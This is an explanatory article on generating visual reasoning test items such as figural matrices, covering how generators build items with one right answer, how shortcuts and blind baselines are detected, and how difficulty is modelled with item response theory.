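# Generating visual reasoning test items: difficulty control, wrong answers and shortcuts

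## What a generated reasoning item is, and what counts as a shortcut

A visual reasoning test is a series of picture puzzles in which the solver must work out a pattern from the picture and apply it. Raven's Progressive Matrices (1938) is the best-known example. Psychologists use such tests to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems that depend little on schooling. AI researchers use them to test whether models that take images as input can reason about those images. Test makers used to draw every puzzle by hand. Many now write a generator instead, a program that turns a set of parameters and a random seed into a puzzle with a known answer. Psychologists call this automatic item generation.

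### The parts of an item

The most common format is the figural matrix. In a simple example, a grid of three rows and three columns has one small shape in every cell except the bottom right one, which is empty. The shapes in each row follow the order circle, square, triangle. They sit at the top of their cells in the top row, at the centre in the middle row and at the bottom in the bottom row. Under the grid are four candidates for the empty cell. The correct one is a triangle at the bottom, and the others are a triangle at the top, a square at the bottom and a circle at the centre.

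The whole problem is an item, and the grid that poses it is the stem. Each drawn figure is an element, and its variable properties, such as shape, colour, size or position, are its attributes. A rule determines how an attribute changes across the stem. This item has two rules, one for shape and one for position. The four candidate answers are the options, and the three wrong ones are distractors. Usage differs between fields. *Construction and Validation of the HeiQ* (Pallentin, Danner and Rummel, 2023) calls rules "operations" and the right option the "attractor", and computer scientists often write "object" for element.

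The example resembles the easiest puzzles in MaRs-IB, a free bank of 80 matrix puzzles with four options each. In *An item response theory analysis of the matrix reasoning item bank (MaRs-IB)*, Zorowitz, Chierchia and colleagues (2023) counted up to four elements per cell and up to six rules in the puzzles they studied. Every puzzle in the bank comes in six versions, called clones, which have the same number of elements and rules but different shapes or distractors.

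Clones assume that some features of an item determine its difficulty while others don't affect it. Psychologists call the first kind "radicals" and the second "incidentals". *Automatic Item Generation Measurement Models Respecting the Stochastic Sampling Space* illustrates the distinction with a test in which people memorise lists of numbers. The length of the numbers is the radical and the particular digits are incidental, although the designer may have to exclude numbers like 11 or 222 because they are too easy to remember. Surface features may also affect the difficulty of matrix items. A difficulty parameter is a generator setting that the designer expects to make items harder, such as the number of rules. Measured difficulty is how hard an item proves to be when people or models attempt it, which may differ from what the designer expected.

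### Why testers generate items

Writing reasoning items by hand is slow. Sommer and Arendasy (2025), in *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, describe the usual cycle, in which trained experts write items one at a time, a panel reviews them, the writers revise them, and the items that pass go to a field trial. Yang, Sanyal and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Item Generation of Figural Analogy Problems*, estimate that up to half of handmade items are discarded. Experts are also unreliable judges of how difficult their items are. Across the studies that Sommer and Arendasy review, the correlation between experts' predictions and the difficulty measured in field trials ranged from 0.10 or less to 0.80.

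In most applications where test developers checked, they still threw out 10 to 30 percent of the generated items after trying them on people. The figures for handmade and generated items come from different tests with different criteria, so they can only be compared loosely. The clearer benefit of a generator is that, once the program exists, another thousand items cost very little to write.

Items also become less useful over time, because people remember them and pass them on. According to Sommer and Arendasy, leaked items become easier and separate strong from weak test-takers less well. People who take the identical test twice gain about 0.4 standard deviations on average, against a little over 0.2 when the second test uses different items. When the second test uses clones, which differ from the original items only in surface features, the gain is often almost as large as with identical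 items. Clones stop people from reciting a memorised answer but do much less to prevent gains from practice with the underlying structure.

Researchers also need new items because many prominent matrix tests are under copyright. Zorowitz and colleagues point out that two of the freely available tests contain only 20 and 16 items. Research groups that recruit from the same online labour platforms may therefore be giving the same people the same few puzzles repeatedly.

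AI research raised the demand for items by orders of magnitude. In 1986 the psychologists Hornke and Habon had university students follow a fixed written procedure by hand, which produced 648 matrices. The Procedurally Generated Matrices dataset, which Barrett and colleagues built in 2018 to train and test neural networks, has 1.2 million. Newer generators often serve both purposes too. *AdaLoop* (2026) introduces VisRO, a generator with four difficulty levels for training and ordinary testing, plus harder or differently drawn items for checking whether a skill carries over. New items also reduce the risk that the test was in a model's training data. *VRIQ* (2026), which took some of its abstract puzzles from public civil-service and aptitude tests, acknowledges that it cannot fully rule this out.

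### Inferring the rules or eliminating the options

Psychologists distinguish two strategies for solving a matrix item. In constructive matching, the solver studies the stem, infers the rules, imagines the missing cell and then looks for it among the options. In response elimination, the solver looks at the options early and rules out the implausible ones.

Elimination can involve a fair amount of reasoning or none. In the example above, someone who notices only that the shapes in the bottom row sit low has used one of the two rules, and can discard the triangle at the top and the circle at the centre, which leaves two options. A solver can also find the right answer with the grid covered up, by using the counting strategy of choosing the option whose features recur most often among the options. Two of the four options are triangles, two sit at the bottom, and only the right answer is both.

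Eye-tracking studies link these strategies to performance. Hannon (2025), in *Sources of Individual Differences in Children's Matrix Problem-Solving Abilities*, recorded the gaze of 67 children aged about seven. The better solvers looked longer at the matrix than at the options, and the weaker solvers spent more time on the options than the better ones did. *The Development of Relational Reasoning* also reports that, in children and adults, constructive matching was associated with higher scores and elimination with lower ones. These are correlations, and the causation could well run the other way, because a child who cannot find the rule has only the options to go on. In the second study, older children and adults used parts of the elimination strategy more often as the problems became harder, which fits this explanation.

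Pallentin and colleagues argue that elimination harms the test even if it goes with low scores, because the score then mixes ability with choice of strategy. They cite evidence that a person who constructs the answer can outscore someone with more working memory who eliminates. The test would then agree less well with other measures of the ability it is supposed to capture.

One way to stop people from solving an item by elimination is to remove the answer options. *Log File Times as Indicators of Structured Figural Matrix Processing* mentions formats in which people draw the missing cell or build it pixel by pixel by clicking. These formats don't rule out every other shortcut.

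### What counts as a shortcut

The standard account of shortcuts in machine learning is *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines a shortcut as a decision rule that succeeds on test data resembling the training data but fails when conditions change. As an example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance once the shapes could appear elsewhere, because it had learned location rather than shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller, and nothing in the training pictures indicated that shape was the feature that mattered.

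Other papers define shortcuts differently. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is concerned with shortcuts that make the image redundant, which would exclude the counting strategy in a matrix whose options are pictures. *VRIQ* screened some of its puzzles for options that a solver could identify without applying the intended rule, a criterion that would include the counting strategy. For generated items, the useful definition is the broad one, in which a shortcut is any cue that predicts the right answer without the reasoning the item should test.

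This makes the designer's intention part of the definition, and intentions can be disputed. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes some awkward cases. It used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles in which the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a transformation and must produce the output for a new grid, with no options to eliminate. Models attempted the puzzles both as pictures and as tables of numbers, with an arbitrary number for each colour, and had to state the rule they used. In one puzzle the intended rule was to return the colour in the middle. Working from the numbers, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 proposed taking the least frequent values, sorting them and returning the second smallest. This rule fitted every demonstration and gave the correct output.

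When OpenAI's o3 worked from text with a programming tool, about 27 percent of its correct outputs came with rules that were unintended or wrong. The figure for people was about 7 percent, though roughly 19 percent of the human rules behind correct answers were too unclear or incomplete to classify, and people were shown pictures while o3 was given numbers. Beger and colleagues reasonably do not count the unintended rules as errors. They are a problem only if the score is read as a measure of humanlike abstraction. The models are from 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

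### Chance level and the blind test

Reading stated rules one by one takes a lot of work. A blind test takes less. The experimenter withholds the image or the stem, depending on the suspected cue, and still asks for an answer. Removing every picture shows whether the wording or the position of the right option gives the answer away. To catch the counting strategy in a matrix item, the experimenter has to hide the stem and leave the options visible.

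The yardstick is the chance level, the share of right answers that guessing yields. With *k* options it is 1/*k*, so 25 percent for four options and 12.5 percent for eight. Psychologists build this floor into their statistical models. Zorowitz and colleagues write the probability that a person answers an item correctly as

P(correct) = γ + (1 − γ) × 1 / (1 + e^−(αθ − β)),

where θ is the person's ability, β the item's difficulty, α how sharply the item separates stronger from weaker people, and γ the guessing rate, which they fix at 0.25. However low the ability, the probability never drops below one quarter.

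If the material left in a blind test carries no information about which option is right, no method of choosing can beat 1/*k* on average. A blind score above that level, by more than luck would explain, therefore means that the material leaks information about the answer. On 100 four-option items, guessing gives an average of 25 percent with a standard error of about 4 points, so a score of 30 percent could easily be luck, while 40 percent is unlikely to be.

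*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) introduces BedBench, a set of generated tasks about objects made of blocks. As a control, its designers turned one block-counting task into five-option questions and always put the right answer third. Given no images, the model Gemma4-31B chose the third option every time and scored 100 percent, when chance would give 20 percent.

The same work shows why 1/*k* is not always the right comparison. On a task with numerical answers, three models given no images answered "3" to every question and were right 43 percent of the time because 3 was a common answer. The designers therefore report a best-constant baseline, the score from always giving the most frequent answer.

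Repeated attempts also shift the baseline. For *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of 522 visual tasks, the designers ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra three times without the images. It passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 on all three attempts. If those 67 had been two-choice questions answered by coin flip, about ten would have been passed every time, so there is no sign of a stable group of tasks that the model can solve without the images. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) examines a rule that flags a question if any of five models answers it correctly without the image. The rule flagged 86 percent of the yes/no questions, but random guessing by five models would have led it to flag 97 percent. It also flagged 17.5 percent of the open-ended questions, where guessing is a much weaker explanation because they have no chance level.

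The wording of the prompt can also affect how well a model scores without the image. In *MIRAGE* (2026), GPT-5.1 scored lower when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when it was given only the question. A near-chance score without the image is therefore weak evidence that an item has no shortcuts, especially since a solver trained on similar items may learn cues that an untrained one misses.

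A high blind score also needs interpretation. GPT-4o answered 52.3 percent of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a knowledge-heavy benchmark, without seeing the images, and Brown and colleagues attribute this mostly to the model's prior knowledge of the world. Such knowledge is little help with circles and triangles in a grid, so a high blind score on generated matrices probably comes from how the generator builds the items. A small excess over chance may still be acceptable. Yang and colleagues argue that most distractors have to share features with the right answer, or solvers would spot it too easily, and that this justifies a stem-blind score slightly above 12.5 percent, the chance level for eight options.

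### What a generator has to achieve

A generator of reasoning items should therefore meet two requirements. First, its difficulty parameters should predict measured difficulty, so that test makers can assemble a test of known difficulty without first trying every item on people. Second, only the intended reasoning should lead to the answer. Epifania, Brancaccio and colleagues (2026), in *Generation of rule-based matrices with the matRiks package*, apply the second requirement to distractors, which should resemble the right answer so closely that only someone who has found the rules can identify it. *Game2Real-Bench* (2026), which generates puzzles from toy games, applies it to the whole question, where the image must determine the answer and the wording must not.

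A generator that fails the second demand will tend to fail the first. Adding a third rule to the example item makes it harder for people who infer the rules from the grid, but hardly any harder for people who only count features among the options. The new item's measured difficulty then depends on how many solvers have discovered the counting trick, and the number of rules is a poor predictor of that difficulty.

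## How a generator turns parameters into a picture with one right answer

A generator picks the rules, draws a picture that obeys them and records the answer that follows from them, so it never has to work back from the picture to the rules as a solver does. Making sure that no other answer fits equally well takes more care, and generators differ a good deal in how thoroughly they do this.

### A procedure for people to follow

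Hornke and Habon used this procedure in 1986, before the programs that now carry it out existed. They treated writing an item as solving one in reverse. According to Yang and colleagues, the student writers made three choices, each from a short fixed list, which left them little room for personal style.

The writer began by picking one of eight rules. Identity keeps every cell the same, and progression steadily increases an attribute such as size. Four of the rules form the third cell from the parts of the first two. Addition keeps all the parts, subtraction removes the second cell's parts from the first, intersection keeps only the parts that both cells share, and exclusive union keeps only the parts that occur in one cell but not both. The list also included ways of distributing three hollow or solid shapes over the cells.

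The writer then chose a direction, along the rows or down the columns. If the item had two rules, the writer also chose how to combine them. Separation gives each rule its own element. For example, a square grows while the lines next to it follow an addition rule. Integration applies both rules to one element, such as a square that grows along the rows and darkens down the columns. Embedding applies them to different parts of one element.

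The students used a given set of shapes and combined at most two rules. Eight rules and two directions give only 16 one-rule structures, so much of the variety in their hundreds of items had to come from pairs of rules and from the shapes.

A person who draws an item may notice by looking at it that a second answer fits, but a program needs a definition of a valid item that is precise enough to compute with.

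### An item as a set of constraints

Two computer scientists supplied such a definition in 2015. Wang and Su, in *Automatic Generation of Raven's Progressive Matrices*, write each rule as a formula of first-order logic:

∃α ∀i ∈ {1, 2, 3} ∃o₁, o₂, o₃: ρ(o₁, i, 1) ∧ ρ(o₂, i, 2) ∧ ρ(o₃, i, 3) ∧ P(τ(o₁, α), τ(o₂, α), τ(o₃, α))

Here ρ(o, i, j) means that element o lies in row i and column j, and τ(o, α) is o's value for attribute α. In words, for some attribute α, every row contains three elements, one per column, whose values for α fit the pattern P. A similar formula covers rules that run down the columns.

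The pattern P belongs to one of three families. In a unary pattern, each cell determines the next, as when a shape grows by a fixed amount. In a binary pattern, two cells determine the third through a logical operation. AND keeps what both cells contain, OR keeps what either contains, and XOR, the exclusive union that Hornke and Habon used, keeps what only one contains. In a ternary pattern, the three cells together make up a fixed set, such as an arrow, a wave and a curve, in any order. Yang and colleagues point out that the ternary family would be enough, because a relation in which one cell determines the next is also a relation among three cells. They would still keep the families separate, since people probably need different amounts of working memory for them.

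With the rules in this form, completing the stem is a constraint satisfaction problem, a search for values that meet several conditions at once. The constraints are the patterns that hold in both complete rows, and the solver must fill the last cell so that the third row meets them too.

Wang and Su call an item well-formed if it meets three conditions. It must have at least one constraint. Exactly one option must satisfy all the constraints, which they call correctness. If the solver overlooks any one constraint, at least two options must satisfy the rest, which they call necessity.

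The simple item with circles, squares and triangles passes this test, because only one option obeys both of its rules and a solver who misses either rule is left with two options. Well-formedness guards against ambiguity but not against shortcuts, so the item is well-formed even though the counting strategy solves it with the grid covered up.

To build a matrix, the program draws a number of constraints at random. For each one, it picks an attribute and a pattern and computes three rows of values that fit. It then either creates new elements to carry these values or adds the attribute to existing elements, much as Hornke and Habon's students chose between separation and integration. Finally, it can add irrelevant variation to make the item harder. The program averaged under four milliseconds per item on an ordinary desktop computer, for items with one to seven constraints. It could not reproduce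 several items in Raven's advanced test because they rely on transformations that Wang and Su had not programmed, although those transformations would fit the three families.

The argument that such items have one right answer assumes that no pattern appears in the first two rows by accident. By definition, an item's constraints are all the patterns that hold in those rows, but when Wang and Su argue that the program's output is well-formed, they count only the patterns that the program put there on purpose. They do require that irrelevant variation add no further legal pattern, so the guarantee depends on how well the program enforces that requirement.

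### From triples to pixels

*Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (Barrett, Hill and colleagues, 2018) borrowed heavily from this design for its Procedurally Generated Matrices. It describes each rule as a triple [*r*, *o*, *a*] of a relation, a kind of object and an attribute. For instance, [progression, shape, colour] means that the shapes get steadily lighter or darker. The generator works in four steps.

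1. It samples between one and four triples. There are five relations (progression, AND, OR, XOR and consistent union, which is Wang and Su's ternary pattern), two kinds of object (shapes and lines) and five attributes (size, type, colour, position and number).
2. It samples values for the attributes named in the triples, in such a way that the values obey the relations.
3. It samples values for all the other attributes, without creating a further rule.
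4. It renders the resulting description as pixels.

The first step could draw on 5 × 2 × 5 = 50 triples, but Barrett and colleagues allow only 29. In their matrices, lines vary only in colour and type, and line type cannot follow a progression because vertical, horizontal and diagonal lines have no natural order. Number and position cannot both have rules in the same matrix, because the number of shapes in a cell equals the number of filled positions. An arithmetic progression on number, for example, is incompatible with an XOR on position. The 29 triples form 406 pairs, and excluding the six that combine number with position leaves the 400 that Barrett and colleagues report.

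The second step can turn the same triples into many different-looking items with the same underlying problem. Shapes come in seven types, ten sizes and ten shades of grey, a cell can hold from zero to nine of them, and there are six types of line. Because the triples are explicit, Barrett and colleagues could keep some of them out of the training items and use them only in the test.

The generator has two settings for the third step. In the easier one, every attribute without a rule keeps a single value throughout the matrix. For example, all shapes might have the same size. In the harder one, these attributes vary at random. Barrett and colleagues call this distraction, and it is also common in Raven's harder items. The term is unrelated to "distractors", which are wrong answer options.

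A generator can also compute each cell from a formula, without a relation or a separate sampling step. The matrix task in the *TACIT Benchmark*, a set of generated visual puzzles from 2026, numbers the rows and columns from 0 and has two kinds of rule. In the simpler kind, an attribute's value depends only on the column, while in the harder kind it depends on (row + column) mod 3, the remainder after dividing the sum by 3. If remainders 0, 1 and 2 give a circle, square and triangle, the harder rule produces the rows circle, square, triangle; square, triangle, circle; and triangle, circle, square. The last cell is in row 2 and column 2, so the sum is 4, the remainder is 1 and the answer is a square.

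### A matrix with two rules, cell by cell

If Barrett and colleagues' generator draws the triples [progression, shape, number] and [XOR, line, type], and both rules run along the rows, it can fill the grid as follows.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 circle; vertical | 2 circles; horizontal | 3 circles; vertical and horizontal |
| Row 2 | 3 circles; falling diagonal and horizontal | 4 circles; falling and rising diagonals | 5 circles; horizontal and rising diagonal |
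| Row 3 | 2 circles; vertical and rising diagonal | 3 circles; rising and falling diagonals | ? |

For the circles, the generator needs a starting number for each row (here 1, 3 and 2) and a step (one). That gives 1, 2 and 3 in the top row; 3, 4 and 5 in the middle row; and 2, 3 and 4 in the bottom row.

For the lines, the generator samples the contents of the first two cells in each row and computes the third. In the top row, the first cell has a vertical line and the second a horizontal one. They share nothing, so XOR keeps both. In the middle row, both cells contain the falling diagonal, so XOR removes it and leaves the horizontal line and the rising diagonal. In the bottom row, both cells contain the rising diagonal, so XOR removes it and leaves the vertical line and the falling diagonal. The missing cell therefore has four circles, a vertical line and a falling diagonal.

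The generator must also set everything that the triples don't specify. In the easier setting, all the shapes are circles of one size and one shade of grey, and all the lines are black. The number of circles changes, so their positions can't stay constant, and the generator has to scatter them without forming a pattern. Finally, it draws each cell as an 80-by-80-pixel image and blanks out the last one.

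The solver has to work through these steps backwards. The top row alone fits two rules for the lines, because OR also keeps the lines from both cells when they have none in common. The middle row rules out OR, which would put three lines in its third cell.

### Rules that nobody intended

A small change would make this item ambiguous. If the first cell in the middle row contained only the falling diagonal and the second only the rising one, the third would contain both. The first two cells would again share no lines, so OR and XOR would both hold in the two complete rows. For the missing cell, XOR gives a vertical line and a falling diagonal, and OR gives those two plus the rising diagonal. Both relations are on the generator's list, so the two answers are equally justified. The condition in the third step does not exclude this case, because it concerns only the attributes without a rule.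 A generator would also have to test its other relations against the attributes that have one.

Checking against the generator's list of rules may not be enough either. For example, the first row of a puzzle could contain 1, 2 and 3 circles, the second 2, 4 and 6, and the third 3, 4 and a blank. If the numbers rise in equal steps, the answer is 5. But in both complete rows the third number is also the sum of the first two, which makes the answer 7. Barrett and colleagues have no addition rule for numbers, so a check that used only their relations would miss the second answer. A person taking the test doesn't know which rules are on the list and might choose 7.

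Whether an item has one right answer also depends on how exactly the generator defines its rules. Barrett and colleagues describe a progression as values that strictly increase along a row or column. Taken literally, this would allow any number above 3 in the bottom row of the worked example. One of their sample items has an *arithmetic* progression, in which the steps are equal, and only this stricter definition leads to a single number. Under the looser one, the item has a single right answer only if just one of the options is large enough.

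Accidental rules in the other attributes are not especially rare. Suppose each cell's shade of grey is drawn at random from ten. Of the 1,000 ways to shade a row of three cells, 120 (12 percent) are strictly increasing. Both complete rows are strictly increasing in about 1.4 percent of matrices, and counting columns as well raises this to just under 3 percent. A training set of 1.2 million items, each with one such random attribute, would therefore contain over 30,000 matrices with an extra progression that may lead to the wrong answer. Generators need the condition against spurious rules for this reason, especially in the harder setting, which has several random attributes.

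Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that someone could find a reason for choosing any of the candidates. They count an answer as correct if it is consistent with the process that generated the matrix, and observe that this tends to be the answer with the simplest justification. This definition is workable for a neural network that has trained on a huge number of items and so could learn which relations occur. It is less suitable for a person who has never seen the format and has to guess what kinds of rules are possible. Barrett and colleagues thought a human baseline would be misleading because people lack this training.

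An item can also look ambiguous on the screen even when the program gives it one right answer. The program stores ten shades of grey as distinct numbers, but neighbouring shades look much alike. Barrett and colleagues restricted colour and size to four clearly distinct values each in the sample items they printed for readers, while the dataset has all ten.

### A scene and a program

Unintended rules are a problem because the intended rule is hidden. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) instead states the task in words. Its generator produces a picture of simple solid objects, a question about the picture and the answer.

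The program first places between three and ten objects at random on a flat surface. Each is a cube, a sphere or a cylinder, in one of two sizes, two materials and eight colours. The program records the scene in a scene graph, which lists each object's attributes and position and links objects by their spatial relations, such as one being to the left of another. The 3D software Blender then renders an image from this graph.

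The question also exists in two forms, an English sentence and a small program that runs on the scene graph. For "How many red things are there?" the program is

count(filter_color(red, scene()))

The program runs from the inside out. The innermost function fetches all the objects in the scene, the next keeps the red ones, and the last counts them. If the scene graph lists two red objects, the answer is 2. Longer questions chain more functions together. To answer "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?", the program finds the sphere, collects the objects to its right, keeps the cube and looks up its colour.

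Johnson and colleagues generated these programs from 90 question families. Each family has a program template with slots for values such as a colour or a shape, and on average about four English templates that express the same program. For each question, the generator chooses a family, fills in the slots, runs the program on the scene graph to get the answer, and puts the same values into one of the English templates. This produced nearly a million questions about 100,000 images. A separate sampling step evens out the distribution of answers within each family.

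Many ways of filling the slots produce bad questions. Johnson and colleagues distinguish two kinds. If there are several cubes to the right of the sphere, the question about the cube's colour is *ill-posed*, because "the cube" could be any of them. If the scene has only one cube, the question has one right answer but is *degenerate*, because the solver can ignore the sphere and just look for the cube. Wang and Su's necessity condition excludes the equivalent defect in matrices, which is a rule that the solver never needs.

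The generator fills a question's slots one at a time and checks the scene graph as it goes. If a scene has no spheres, it can drop every question about what lies to the right of a sphere without filling the remaining slots. Trying random values and discarding the bad questions would take too long, since a question family can have up to 19 slots and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of slots.

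The meaning of everyday words like "behind" depends on the viewpoint and the context, so Johnson and colleagues defined them geometrically. They project the camera's line of sight onto the ground, and one object is behind another if it lies further along that direction. The generator also prevents objects from intersecting, keeps each at least partly visible, and leaves a small horizontal and vertical margin between the centres of any two objects in the image. Without the margin, the scene graph could place a cube to the left of a sphere when the difference was too small for anyone to see in the picture.

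A CLEVR question has a single answer because its sentence specifies a program, and running that program on a known scene gives one result. The generator only has to make sure that each phrase refers to the intended objects, which it can check against a complete list of the objects in the scene. Uniqueness is less simple in a matrix, where the solver sees the results and has to infer the program, so the answer is unique only relative to a set of rules that the solver might consider. Because CLEVR specifies the program, it doesn't test whether a solver can discover a rule.

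### Seeds

Both kinds of generator make thousands of random choices, but anyone with the right inputs can repeat them exactly. Computers usually make such choices with a formula that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of numbers with no visible order. The same seed produces the same sequence, and therefore the same item, as long as the program and its other settings stay the same. This holds even when the generator rejects a candidate item, because it can continue with the next numbers in the sequence.

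Medeiros (2026) generated all 6,000 puzzles in *TACIT Benchmark* from a global starting seed of 42. Each puzzle has a small file that stores its seed and difficulty settings, so anyone with the code can rebuild a single puzzle or the whole set. This makes errors traceable, but it also lets people regenerate the answers from a published seed, so tests that have to stay secret need seeds that nobody can guess.

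Different seeds can produce the same puzzle. In CLEVR, 17,335 of the roughly 150,000 test questions also appear word for word in the training set, though with different images. *Game2Real-Bench* used separate seeds and different layouts for its test and training puzzles, and still compared the content and images of the two sets to remove any overlap.

### Searching for a second answer

For many puzzles, the program can check directly whether a second solution exists. This is easiest when the rules are part of the item, as in a sudoku, because the set of possible answers is then finite and well defined.

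If the set of possible answers is small, the program can check every one. *NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for some of its generated puzzles, most of which are text rather than pictures. In one type, the solver reads a list of statements about a crime with 9 to 14 suspects and has to work out who is guilty. Each suspect is either guilty or innocent, so there are between 2⁹ = 512 and 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possibilities. The program tests each one against the statements and rejects the puzzle unless exactly one is consistent with them.

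Larger puzzles, such as TACIT's logic grids, call for backtracking. The solver has to place coloured symbols in a square grid so that each occurs once in every row and column, an arrangement known as a Latin square. The clues are pictures: arrows that tie a symbol to a row or column, marks that forbid a placement, and connectors that require neighbouring cells to be the same or different. There are 576 Latin squares of size four, used for the easy puzzles, and more than 800 million of size six, used for the hard ones. A backtracking program fills in one cell at a time, and as soon as a symbol breaks a rule, it goes back and tries a different one. It doesn't have to list every grid, because rejecting one symbol near the start can eliminate millions of them.

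To check that a solution is unique, the search must continue after finding it until it finds a second or runs out of possibilities. Suppose the top row of a three-row grid is circle-square-triangle. The middle row can then be square-triangle-circle or triangle-circle-square, and each choice determines the bottom row. The search would find two solutions, so the generator would have to add a clue. One clue in any cell of the middle row is enough, because the two solutions differ in all three of those cells.

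Constraint propagation, a third method, uses only forced moves. Choi and colleagues apply it to Minesweeper, where each visible number shows how many neighbouring cells contain mines. In one of their boards, a 1 in the top row has two hidden neighbours. One also touches a 0, so it can't be a mine and the other must be. Each deduction may make another possible. If forced moves settle every cell, the solution is unique. If they run out early, the solution may still be unique, but it takes a search to find out. At the two harder levels, the generator uncovers cells until only one arrangement of mines is possible, so it doesn't have to discard ambiguous boards.

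None of these methods carries over fully to a matrix, because the program can only search through the rules it has been given. It can test whether each rule holds in the two complete rows and, if so, compute what belongs in the last cell. If two rules give different answers and both answers are among the options, the item is ambiguous. This check would catch the confusion of OR with XOR, but it would miss the addition of circles unless addition were on the list of rules.

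Pictures of objects in space raise a further problem, since a program can calculate differences that are too small to see. *Spatial CAPTCHA* (Kharlamova, He and colleagues, 2025) generates items about rotation, viewpoint and folding that are meant to tell human visitors to a website from automated ones. Each type of item has a specification that lists the geometric relation being tested, the parameters and their ranges, and the components that build the scene, the distractors and the picture. Before the program draws the final image, validators check the scene and reject it if objects intersect, the contrast is too low, an angle or a depth differs by too little, or more than one option is right.

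Kharlamova and colleagues, for example, screen shapes for symmetry. An item may show a flat shape and ask which option is the same shape rotated, with mirror images as distractors. If the shape has an axis of symmetry, its mirror image is also a rotated copy, so the distractor is also a correct answer.

Generators compute the answer from the scene, never from the picture, so a change of colour or lighting can't make the recorded answer wrong. But the recorded answer also stays right when the picture doesn't show what the solver needs, for instance because one object covers another. The margins and visibility checks have to prevent such pictures, and they are only as reliable as their assumptions about what people can see.

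### Three views and many solids

One task in TACIT can mark a valid answer wrong because its generator accepts ambiguous items. The solver sees the front, top and side views of a solid made of small cubes, each as a grid of filled and empty squares, and has to draw the solid at an angle. The scoring program compares the drawing with one stored image and requires a structural similarity of at least 0.99999, where 1 means identical. Medeiros notes that several solids may produce the same three views.

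Many different solids can share the same front, top and side views. A block of eight cubes, two in each direction, looks like a filled 2 × 2 square in all three. Removing any one cube leaves the views unchanged, because another cube lines up with the gap in each direction. The views change only when two neighbouring cubes are missing, so 35 arrangements share them, from the full block down to four cubes that touch only along their edges. Some of these would fall apart, but the eight with a single cube missing would not. Seven of those eight look different from the full block when drawn at an angle, and in the eighth the gap is hidden at the back. If the stored image showed the full block, the program would mark a drawing of any of the seven wrong, even though the solver had made no error of reasoning.

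TACIT uses this ambiguity as a difficulty parameter. Its generator removes redundant cubes, which are those that can be taken away without changing the views. The setting for this is 0 for easy puzzles, 1 for medium and 2 for hard, so it is positive for 400 of the task's 600 puzzles. If *m* solids fit the views but look different at an angle, a solver who reasons perfectly and then has to guess among them succeeds only one time in *m*. Measured difficulty rises with the setting, but part of the increase comes from unlucky guesses. Medeiros published no model or human results with the benchmark, so the size of that part can't be determined from it.

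The multiple-choice version of the task may still have this problem. One type of distractor adds volume to the correct solid. If that volume is a redundant cube that the generator had removed, the distractor also fits the three views.

For other tasks, TACIT checks the solution itself rather than comparing it with a stored image. In its graph-colouring task, the solver colours the nodes of a network so that no two connected nodes have the same colour. Any valid solution with four colours has 23 others that differ only in which colour goes where, so a comparison with one image would reject nearly all correct answers. The scoring program reads the colours from the drawing and tests them against the rule. When a task in *Game2Real-Bench* has several solutions, the program keeps all of them as correct answers.

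This is harder to do for the solids, because a drawing at an angle hides some of the cubes. Changing the instructions would be simpler. If two solids have the same three views, the solid that combines them has those views too, so each set of views has exactly one largest solid. If the task were to draw that solid, and the generator stored its image, every set of views would have a single right answer.

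## Setting difficulty by counting elements and rules: what human data show

To control difficulty, a designer can most easily vary the number of elements in a cell and the number of rules. In studies covering several thousand people, items with more elements or rules were harder on average, but items with the same counts often differed greatly in difficulty.

### Why more elements and rules should make an item harder

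The standard explanation is Carpenter, Just and Shell's 1990 theory of how people solve Raven's matrices. Preuß and Preckel (2025) describe its two processes in *Using Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Evaluate the Two-Process Theory of Matrix Reasoning*. In correspondence finding, the solver compares cells in pairs to work out which element in one cell goes with which in the next, and what has changed. In goal management, the solver remembers the rules found so far while looking for the next one, then combines them into an answer.

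When each cell contains more elements, there are more ways to match them with the elements in the next cell. A single shape can be matched in only one way. If any attribute can change, three shapes can be matched in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, and four shapes in 24. When an item has more rules, the solver has more partial results to remember. In the matrix with circles and lines, the solver has to remember that the answer contains four circles while working out its lines. With a third rule, for shade, the solver would have to remember another result.

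The evidence for the memory part of this account is mixed. Preuß and Preckel review studies in which the correlation between working memory and matrix scores ranges from low to high. If memory for partial results were the main obstacle, the advantage of people with good working memory should grow as the number of rules rises, but newer studies don't consistently find this. However, teaching people the rules beforehand tends to strengthen the correlation with working memory, perhaps because scores then depend less on discovering the rules.

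### A difficulty for each item and a weight for each feature

The share of people who solve an item is an awkward measure of its difficulty, because it depends on who took the test. The Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, separates the two. It gives every person an ability θ and every item a difficulty σ on the same scale:

P(correct) = e^(θ − σ) / (1 + e^(θ − σ))

When a person's ability equals an item's difficulty, the chance of success is 50 percent. It is 27 percent if the item is one unit harder and 73 percent if it is one unit easier. Each extra unit of difficulty divides the odds of success by e, or about 2.7.

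The model has no guessing rate, and it assumes that all items have equal discrimination, meaning that they separate stronger from weaker people equally sharply. This equality often holds only roughly. Pallentin and colleagues got a better fit when they let discrimination differ between items, as did Preuß and Preckel.

A Rasch analysis estimates each item's difficulty from people's answers, but it doesn't explain why one item is harder than another. The linear logistic test model adds an explanation by writing the difficulty of item *j* as a weighted sum of its features:

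σⱼ = Σₖ qⱼₖ ηₖ

Here qⱼₖ is the number of times feature *k* occurs in item *j*, and ηₖ is the difficulty that the feature contributes. A constant fixes the zero point of the scale. The designer can fill in the table of q values, known as the Q-matrix, before anyone has seen the items, but has to estimate the weights η from data. If the weights also hold for new items, the designer can calculate an item's difficulty without trying it on people.

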